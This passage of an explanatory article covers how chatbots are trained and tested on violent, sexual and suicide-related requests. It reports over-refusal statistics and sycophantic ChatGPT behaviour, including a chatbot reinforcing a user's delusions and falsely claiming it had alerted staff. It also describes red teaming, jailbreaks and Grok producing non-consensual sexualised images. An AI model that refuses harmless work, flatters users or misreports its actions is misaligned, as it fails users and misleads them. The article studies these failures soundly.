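# Whether chatbots are trained on violent, sexual and suicide-related prompts, and why developers say safety requires it

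## How does a chatbot learn to answer a harmful request?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers written requests using a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people ask for ordinary things, such as a recipe or a summary of an email. Some ask for help hurting someone, for sexual material, or about ending their own lives. Developers prepare the models for these requests by training them on examples, many of which people write, read and label.

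*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a short guide from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divides the work into four steps: pre-training, post-training, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. During post-training, a chatbot learns nearly everything it knows about refusing or helping, but this step is hard to understand without some idea of pre-training.

### From predicting text to answering people

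In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, with web pages as the biggest ingredient. The chip maker NVIDIA, which publishes unusually full accounts of how it trains its Nemotron models, used 25 trillion tokens for one of the smaller ones, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

This stage produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. An explainer from the University of New Mexico gives two versions of a small open model the same message, from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The base version just continues the text. A model needs post-training before it treats the message as a question to answer.

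Base models also almost never refuse requests, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compares several families of models at different stages of training. The base models were easy to provoke into toxic text, while the versions trained to follow instructions refused reliably. The same training made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

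The later stages of training, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant with particular behaviour. They use far less data, which developers choose much more carefully. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, and other developers follow much the same order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo recipe, reports 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 ranked pairs of answers. CoCoNot, one of the safety collections in that mix, supplies about 11,000 of the answers and 2,200 of the pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which describes a much larger model, lists about 45,000 safety examples in English, or 135,000 with translations into six other languages, alongside some 3.5 million worked solutions to programming-contest problems. The examples that developers prepare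 specifically to teach safety are therefore a small part even of post-training.

### The request and the answer

A *harmful prompt* is a user's message that asks for dangerous, abusive or illegal help, or one that would be dangerous to answer carelessly. For example, a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has not asked for anything wrong, but a careless answer could endanger them. A *harmful response* is a model's answer that supplies or encourages the harm. People often confuse the two. A chatbot trained on violent prompts learns to give the kind of answers that the company paired with them, which may be harmful or safe.

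*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Refusal needs its own label because a chatbot can refuse a harmless request. The paper gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a Python process?", which means how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. A chatbot that declines to discuss violence does no more harm than one that explains the command, but it has failed the user, and a label for harmful responses would not reveal that failure.

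A model can respond harmlessly to a harmful prompt without refusing it, by helping with whatever part of the request is legitimate. OpenAI uses the term "safe completion" for an answer that gives as much help as the safety policy allows.

All of these labels require judgment, and people agree less about whether a response is harmful than about whether the model refused. Rao and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,725 exchanges and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.72 on whether the model had refused, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was harmful. The team also compared the annotators' majority view with labels from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The two matched on 95% of items for refusals, 92% for harmful prompts and 82% for harmful responses.

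### A threat to a neighbour

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the man next door plays music until two in the morning, and asks for a note that will frighten him into stopping. This is a mild example of a harmful prompt. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar request, for a negative message to a coworker, as an example of a malicious instruction. A developer can turn the request for a frightening note into four kinds of record.

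| Record | What it holds in this case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an example answer | The request, and an answer that declines to threaten anyone but offers a firm, polite note about the noise | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ranked pair of answers | The request and two answers, with the polite note ranked above a threatening one | Training a preference model, or adjusting the chatbot directly |
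| Classifier label | Prompt: harmful. Response: harmless. Refusal: arguable | Training a safety classifier |
| Test case | A similar request that the model has not met in training, with a rule for what counts as a pass | Measuring the finished model |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. It is trained to produce the words of the answer, given the request, so it practises replying to an angry user rather than writing as one. Developers mix example answers to harmful requests with ordinary questions and answers. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a model trained on this mixture learns to reject harmful requests and follow normal ones, typically without losing general ability.

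Somebody still has to decide what the right answer is. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA assigned every safety prompt a response mode. These included offering supportive resources such as a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, and answering only the harmless part of the request. The last mode fits the neighbour request fairly well, since the user has a real grievance and a civil letter might solve it. A stricter developer could reasonably choose the brief refusal. The person who decides doesn't have to write the answer. Bianchi and colleagues had an OpenAI model write safe answers to 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, then reviewed the answers by hand.

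A single example answer shows the model one good reply, but not which of two imperfect replies is better. Ranked pairs of answers provide that information. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out that people find many qualities easy to judge but hard to write down as an exact rule. "Firm without being menacing" is surely one of them. A preference model, which many papers call a reward model, trains on comparisons between answers until it can score new answers as better or less harmful. *RISA* (2026) recounts that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, combined example answers, a preference model and reinforcement learning. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model.

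Here a harmful response does enter the training data, as the rejected answer in a pair. Developers get these responses in different ways. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA deliberately drew unsafe answers from open models, sometimes by disguising the request, and used a safety classifier to identify them. *How I Aligned Your Model* ranked only answers from the model being trained and deliberately added no harmful ones from elsewhere. That model never complied with most of the harmful prompts, so those prompts produced no pairs.

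NVIDIA's pairs also include harmless prompts, for which the lower-ranked answer is a needless refusal. For example, if a user asks for a polite note to a neighbour about late-night music, the lower-ranked answer might say that the chatbot cannot help with harassment. A model trained only on the threatening version of that request could learn to treat any complaint about a neighbour as suspect.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Ultra produce 16 answers to each prompt during a stage that covered safety, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. Sixteen attempts at the neighbour note might include a few threats, a few flat refusals and some usable letters, and what the model learns depends on how the developer scores each kind. OpenAI's recent models also write out a chain of reasoning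 before they reply. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this lets them follow specific safety policies and resist attempts to get round them.

Developers can use safety classifiers to filter training data. NVIDIA, for example, discards example answers that its classifier flags as unsafe. In a finished product, a classifier can also check messages on the way in or out, regardless of what the chatbot has learned. When Rao and colleagues put a classifier called WildGuard between users and a model in 2024, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Classifiers need training examples too. WildGuard's training set had nearly 87,000, more than half of which were prompts with no answer attached.

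Such a classifier would have some trouble labelling the neighbour exchange, because the chatbot declined to write a threat but then wrote a letter. Rao and colleagues found that an early version of their classifier mislabelled several kinds of mixed reply, most of them answers that complied but added caveats or warnings, and they generated extra examples to cover them. Classifiers can also flag harmless material by mistake. NVIDIA's current one, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), has separate scores for how much harmful material it catches and how often it makes this mistake.

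### Looking for failures

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find and fix its faults. A tester who has seen the chatbot decline the request for a threatening note would try again in other ways, and any success shows the developer where the training is weak. The tester may be a person or another model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, recruits workers through data platforms for adversarial testing, safety evaluation and choosing between answers, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also uses attacker models to generate hostile prompts.

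The hardest cases are seldom as explicit as the neighbour request. In OpenAI's most difficult test conversations about self-harm and violence, a harmful intention is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole, not from any single message. A record for such a case has to include the whole conversation, and whoever labels it has to read all of it.

Developers use red-team prompts for both training and testing, but they try to keep the two sets separate because a model trained on the test questions may only have memorised them. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against known kinds of jailbreak, it took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI's main safety tests use conversations representative of difficult ones from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often the model fails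 in ordinary use. OpenAI runs these tests without the outer layer of safeguards, so the scores reflect the model's own behaviour.

A fair test of the neighbour case would need at least two prompts, one asking for the threat and one asking for the polite letter, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the first and fail the second. Bianchi and colleagues built matched pairs of unsafe and safe instructions like these for questions of physical safety.

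Developers sometimes want to know what a model could do if it did not refuse. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of its model for part of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. This version came from earlier in training and lacked the safeguards, but it still occasionally refused.

These four kinds of records come from web text, users' conversations, paid writers, experts and other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists much the same sources for all of the model's training, but mentions safety examples only in its entry on text that other models generate.

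## Are chatbots trained to engage with violent, sexual and suicide-related prompts?

Yes, in the sense that developers train chatbots on such prompts and want them to answer many of them. Developers don't generally want the chatbot to produce whatever the user asked for. Critics also accuse them of tuning chatbots to keep people talking, which is a separate charge with patchier evidence. The word "engage" can refer to any of these things:

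1. The model meets such prompts in training. Developers describe this openly.
2. The chatbot answers instead of refusing. OpenAI's published rules make this the normal case, even on unpleasant subjects.
3. The chatbot produces the content the user asked for. This depends on the request and the company. Most developers allow a good deal of violent fiction and sexual education, and xAI has allowed much more sexual material than OpenAI.
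4. The chatbot holds the user's attention. Some chatbots have done this to a harmful degree, but it remains an allegation that companies set out to achieve it.

### Meeting a prompt and answering it

Judging by the safety examples that NVIDIA and others describe, models are almost certainly trained on this material. OpenAI publishes less about its data but explains the purpose of the training. People mention violence to ChatGPT when they ask about the news, express fear or anger, or write fiction, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company trains the model to distinguish these conversations from threats and real-world planning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe an October 2025 update meant to help one of its models detect signs of distress more accurately and point people towards crisis services.

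OpenAI describes how its models should respond in a public document called the Model Spec. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to assume good intentions and to refuse a request only when a rule requires it. For example, the model should give a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods a list without detailed instructions, but refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and treats this as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model.

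When the model can't do what the user asks, OpenAI usually wants it to give a safe completion rather than only refuse. In one example, a user wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model should decline and offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision. In another, a user wants new taunts for a gay schoolmate, and the model offers jokes that don't put anyone down. When a user is at risk of self-harm, OpenAI says its goal is to calm the situation and guide the person to real-world support.

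OpenAI still wants a flat refusal in some cases, such as a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, where it considers the malicious intent clear. Oddly, its example answer to someone who wants to build a bomb is more forthcoming. The model declines to give instructions but offers to discuss general engineering steps from safe fields such as consumer electronics, though it is unclear who would benefit from that offer.

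### What the published rules allow

The 2025 rules on violence and sex turn mostly on context and detail:

| Subject | What OpenAI allows | What OpenAI rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and physical harm | Neutral, factual information | Detailed, actionable steps |
| Violent extremism | Facts about a group; propaganda quoted and criticised for teaching | Praise or recruitment material, even with a disclaimer |
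| Gore | Depictions that suit science, history, news or art | Extreme gore elsewhere |
| Sex between adults | Medical explanation; a romantic story without explicit detail | Erotica outside suitable contexts; illegal or non-consensual acts |
| Sex involving minors | Non-graphic sex education and accounts of abuse | All sexual content, real or fictional |

OpenAI gives these rules different levels of authority. The rules on minors, extremism and dangerous instructions are "root" rules, which no user, outside developer or later message from OpenAI can override. The rule on erotica and gore is a "system" rule, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age. OpenAI could therefore relax its limits on erotica for adults without changing the rules on minors.

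OpenAI also makes an exception for text that the user supplies. Its models may translate, summarise or classify material that they would not write from scratch, as long as they add nothing harmful. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, and that people such as content moderators need this kind of help. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since then. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 and committed to putting teen safety first, even where that conflicts with other goals. Among other things, the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers. A revision in August 2026 clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. The latest version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, reorganises the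 document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. OpenAI's notes on that version, collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mention changes to some default behaviours but none specifically to the rules on sex or violence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

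OpenAI's April 2026 statement on violence says the company trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to allow historical, educational and preventive questions. It also looks for warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several. Automated systems flag some conversations for trained staff to read. OpenAI may then ban the user, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

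Other companies have broadly similar rules on violence but differ more on sex. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bars customers from generating sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave, lists child sexual abuse material among the few things Claude must never produce, whatever its instructions. For fiction about crime or abuse, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the creative value against the chance that someone is using the story as cover.

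In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app told the model to avoid explicit sexual content and gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. The acceptable use policy that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, issued in January 2025 was much shorter. It banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people, but had no general ban on erotica.

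In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked document of Meta's internal rules, which allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The rules also allowed violent images of adults fighting, but not gore or death.

A published rule is evidence of what a company wants, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that its products did not yet fully follow it. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter limits on self-harm, violence and sexual content. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the children's media charity Common Sense Media had tested it by October and found that the promised guardrails weren't working as described.

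### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI first had to settle its position on erotica in 2021. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team that spring, describes the episode in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of his October 2025 New York Times essay. One prominent customer ran a text-based role-playing game on OpenAI's technology. Many of the stories became sexual, and some involved children or violent abductions. Sometimes the players steered the stories this way, and sometimes the model did. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd.

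After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler writes that the team was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, especially people with poor mental health, rather than about erotica itself. The team had no good tools for managing that risk.

After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and the company began exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. It said it would keep a hard line against sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and revenge porn.

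On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, citing a principle of treating "adult users like adults". After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). This is a reasonable argument about freedom, since adults can buy erotic novels and a company that refuses to write one is making a choice on their behalf.

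Adler objected mainly that Altman had offered little evidence for his claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems among its users. OpenAI had just published figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among users, but no earlier figures to show whether anything had improved. Adler asked for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter. He had left OpenAI after four years there, so his doubts about the 2025 plan rested on what the company had made public.

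OpenAI first aimed to release an erotic version of ChatGPT in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission. Some investors thought it would make little money relative to the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

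Engineers also found it harder than expected to make the models reliably produce sexual content, which OpenAI had trained them to avoid. When they used datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. If the report is right, it is good evidence that OpenAI had not been training ChatGPT to write explicit material on request, and could not make it do so safely just by removing a rule.

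Age checks were another weak point. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI, but the system reportedly misclassified about 10% of users in internal tests. That figure includes both children mistaken for adults and adults mistaken for children. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that it would give users the under-18 version when it was unsure of their age, which should mean that more of the errors affect adults. Still, with hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate among children would expose many of them to the adult version.

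TechSpot reported that OpenAI had confirmed the indefinite hold and attributed it to a shift of focus to other products. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. By September 2026, OpenAI still had no launch date and its restrictions on erotica remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

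### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI chose a more permissive approach. Its chatbot, Grok, is known for a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails. Grok also works inside X, Musk's social network, where users could reply to someone's photograph and ask the chatbot to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. Most of these requests targeted women and girls, and the people in the photographs had not consented.

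Cases of users asking Grok for sexualised images of women surfaced in May 2025, and by late December such requests had become a trend. Reuters reviewed requests made to Grok during a ten-minute period on 2 January 2026 and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. A separate analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour.

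In an analysis of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and New Year's Day, about 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined 800 items recovered from Grok's separate website and app and judged that almost a tenth showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. Both analyses estimated age from appearance, and the 800 items were not a random sample of what Grok produces. Musk said on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok.

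xAI tightened access in stages. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, although everyone could still use other routes to the same tool. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Journalists found that verified X users and people on the standalone Grok site could still do so. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

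Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had broken privacy law. When Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

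Adult users' freedom is a weak defence here because, unlike a fictional erotic story, an altered photograph of a neighbour harms someone who had no say. xAI's policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the failure was partly in enforcement.

The counts are evidence of what Grok produced and what xAI left available, but they don't establish whether xAI trained the system to make such pictures or did too little to train it not to.

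### Do companies tune chatbots to hold attention?

Critics also allege that AI companies want long, emotionally involving conversations because heavy use is profitable. The technology writer Mike Elgan made this argument in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), on the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and it has stricter limits on several kinds of harmful content. Elgan took these restrictions as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but leaves adults exposed to make money.

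This inference is weak. Teenagers may need limits that many adults would resent, and some of those adults had asked OpenAI for fewer restrictions. The difference between the two versions shows that OpenAI can restrict the chatbot further, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose not to do so for adults.

There is better evidence that chatbots can hold people's attention to a harmful degree. Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, exchanged nearly a million words with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He went without food and sleep to continue. Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler studied the whole exchange. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had alerted OpenAI's staff. Adler argued that OpenAI's own safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation. However,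 a company could end up with such a chatbot through neglect, without aiming for long conversations.

OpenAI came closer to the charge in the spring of 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and reinforced their delusions, then withdrew it. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although Adler says such a test can cost less than $10 in computing. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in OpenAI's tests had been more likely to return daily to this version, and that the company released it despite staff concerns about its tone.

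There is evidence that OpenAI trained on users' approval, and a press report that it counted return visits in favour of a release. This is more than an allegation about motives, but it does not show that OpenAI set out to maximise the time people spend talking, let alone that it used suicidal or violent conversations to do so.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a root rule to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In March 2026, it reduced what it called "teaser-style phrasing" in one model, such as "You'll never believe…", acknowledging that the model had been ending answers in ways that enticed users to ask another question. The company did not say how this behaviour arose.

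Safety training is a different process from rewarding a model for flattery or longer conversations. A developer can train a model on thousands of violent prompts without rewarding longer conversations, and can reward flattering answers using only questions about cooking. The two can look alike from outside, because a safe completion continues a conversation that a refusal might end. But OpenAI wants the model to direct a person in danger to crisis services, professionals and people they trust, which would make little sense if the aim were to keep them on ChatGPT.

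The work on flattery is also unfinished. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its answers more concise and less flattering. The update applied to users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, but did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

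## Why do developers say they need harmful requests as training data?

Developers argue that a model trained only to be helpful will also help people do harm, so it must learn which requests to decline. They say nobody can write a complete rule for identifying those requests, so the model has to learn from examples of both harmful and acceptable ones.

There is good evidence that models trained only to be helpful will assist with harmful requests. But the case that developers need such requests as training data is weaker than it seems, because models learn a good deal about harm during pretraining, before anyone shows them a refusal. The case also differs depending on whether developers use the requests to teach the chatbot, train a safety classifier or test the result.

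### Does a helpful model help with harm?

Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with no safety examples. They then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for illegal ways to make money. Of the first 50 responses they read, 44 were unsafe.

The model could recognize objectionable claims to some extent. It usually gave a safe answer when the team asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. Its fine-tuning had taught it to follow instructions and included little to indicate that it shouldn't follow some of them.

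OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully and that the company had to train later versions to refuse, according to *XSTest* (2023) by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues. The researchers also tested the open model Mistral 7B and found that it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. After they told Mistral, the company added a note saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated.

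Ordinary training data can contain some safety examples by accident. Guanaco, a model trained on a different public collection of conversations, gave 24 unsafe responses out of 50. Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign that the collection included some refusals.

A model can also lose safe behaviour if later training leaves safety out. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model writes reasoned explanations of how to handle harmful and ordinary requests, then trains on them. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, this cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9%.

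Most of the improvement remained after later training on only general material. Models without the extra stage became less safe as the team removed safety examples from fine-tuning. A developer who adopted this method would depend less on harmful requests late in training but would still need them earlier, because the extra stage starts from a pool of 185,000 prompts, some of them unsafe.

### How many examples does it take?

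Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the same 20,000 ordinary instructions. They did this with two sizes of LLaMA and with another model, Falcon. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal. The harmful instructions were reworded questions from the public collection that Anthropic had built with hired workers.

To measure the effect, the team trained another model to score how harmful each response was, and checked the results with OpenAI's moderation tool and by reading responses themselves. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The paper's main figure, 3% safety data, is about 600 examples. The pattern was similar in all three models.

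The safety examples barely reduced general ability. On a standard test of yes-or-no questions, the smaller LLaMA scored 77.16% without them and 77.09% with 2,000. But when the team asked the model trained on 2,000 examples 50 harmless questions that contained alarming words, more than half of its answers were needlessly cautious. The team suspected that the training set had too few harmless questions of that kind.

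This is the best evidence that harmful requests work as training data, and it suggests that a developer may not need many. A small team could write and check 600 examples by hand. But the experiment used small models by today's standards, and the researchers didn't know whether larger ones would need more. They also tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks, and expected skilled attackers to still get through. They didn't sort the requests by subject, so we can't tell whether violence takes more examples than hate speech. Training a model to refuse requests for help with burglary also teaches it very little about how to answer someone who is suicidal.

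The wording of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions still followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. A developer who collects thousands of requests in one style may therefore miss harmful requests that a smaller, more varied set would have covered.

The quality of safety examples can matter more than their number. Training a chatbot on mathematics problems can weaken its existing safeguards, and *DataRx* (2026) reports the effects of mixing safety examples into that training. A small number of examples from a collection called Aegis sharply reduced the success of harmful requests, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another collection, BeaverTails, safety got worse as the proportion of safety examples increased. The paper's tentative explanation is that the BeaverTails examples were noisy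 and the Aegis ones covered too narrow a range of risks.

### Shooting a photo and shooting a person

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates over-refusal by contrasting a user who asks where to shoot a good photo with one who asks how to shoot someone. A model that has seen "shoot" only in requests it should refuse may refuse harmless requests because they contain the word. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting.

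A fair test needs both harmless and unsafe prompts. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and, for contrast, 200 unsafe prompts, most of which are small edits of the harmless ones.

Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It refused 24 of 25 questions that mentioned violence in a plainly safe setting, such as a video game. It also fully refused 40% of requests for simple definitions, such as "What is suicide?". A refusal is a poor answer for someone who asks that out of curiosity, for schoolwork or because they are worried about a friend.

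The model's refusals came from Meta's standing instructions to be careful as well as its training. When the researchers removed those instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 did much better, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones, so a developer can evidently get most of these cases right.

Over-refusal has persisted since then. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, the earlier Claude model Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all the benchmark's prompts. The Claude figure is based on only 12 prompts, each tried five times. It may also partly reflect a choice by Anthropic to be cautious about biology, where a mistake could be very serious. The result is not evidence about how the model handles violence or suicide.

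One way to reduce needless refusals is to add training prompts that are harmless but closely resemble harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of political prompts about the same event or institution, where the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs sharply reduced needless refusals, and the model still refused most of the harmful prompts.

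The proportion of ordinary material matters too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased the harmful starting prompts from 50 to 465 without adding ordinary examples. The share of ordinary examples fell from about half of the mixture to about a tenth, and over-refusal nearly doubled. These early checks used only a few dozen test items, but the result is consistent with the LLaMA experiment.

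Kim and Kim tried a remedy other than near-matches. They kept the harmful requests and changed the answers. They noticed that a typical safe answer combines a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a reason. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples whose answers contained either both parts or only one.

Llama 3.1 properly answered 39% of the harmless prompts from XSTest after training on responses that contained both a stock refusal and a reason. When the researchers removed the stock refusal and kept the reason, the figure rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the reasons named the specific act and its danger, the model answered 80% of the harmless prompts.

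Another of their experiments shows how a model learns to refuse harmless questions. They restored the stock refusal only for harmful requests that contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256 examples. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share it answered about drugs didn't change.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Think Before Refusal* by adding reasoning before the refusal. This raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that their largest Llama 2 model answered from 64% to 96%, with no loss of safety on their tests. Only 200 of their 2,000 examples were harmful requests.

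Both methods greatly reduced over-refusal without relying on a special set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the claim that a model must see examples on both sides of the line is too strong. But both still trained the model on harmful requests.

### Refusals without the requests

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested whether a model needs to see the harmful requests. Its method, response tuning, removes every request from the training data and leaves only the answers, so the model learns what an assistant's answers look like without seeing which request led to each one.

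The team took 1,000 ordinary answers and added up to 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, without the requests. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same answers with the requests attached. They tried this with four pretrained models and three collections of ordinary answers, then measured how often each model refused unsafe requests from four public tests. These are some of the average refusal rates:

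| Model and source of ordinary answers | Answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 refusals | Requests and answers, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIMA | 38% | 85% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Alpaca | 21% | 45% | 90% |

In the best cases, a model that never trained on harmful requests learned to refuse them almost as well as one that did. It must already have been able to recognise many of them from pretraining, and training on refusals taught it how to respond. An and colleagues found no substantial difference in needless refusals.

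But the results varied a lot. Training with the requests attached gave a higher refusal rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, often by a wide margin. With Mistral and Alpaca, response tuning produced a model that refused only about half of the unsafe requests, which no company could accept in a product. An and colleagues present the method as a way to find out what models already know and don't recommend it as a practical way to train one.

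The refusals also contained some information about harmful requests, because an OpenAI model had written them in reply to real ones and many name what they refuse, such as violence towards animals. A developer could probably write similar refusals directly from a safety policy, but the experiment didn't test this.

Response tuning replaces only supervised fine-tuning. In preference training and reinforcement learning, a model usually needs a request before it can produce answers to compare or score, so a developer who uses those methods to improve how a model handles violent requests will need some violent requests.

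The experiment showed that a chatbot can learn a crude form of refusal from refusals alone, which weakens the claim that it cannot learn to refuse without harmful requests. Including the requests makes refusal much more reliable, and they are probably more important for difficult cases, such as telling a crime novelist from someone planning a crime. An and colleagues mostly tested plain harmful instructions, so their results provide little evidence about such cases. These benefits are a good argument for using some harmful requests, but they don't justify collecting as many as possible.

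### Do safety classifiers need more?

Safety classifiers are built to recognise harm, so they seem to need examples of it. Recent work suggests that developers have plenty of examples but that the wording varies too little.

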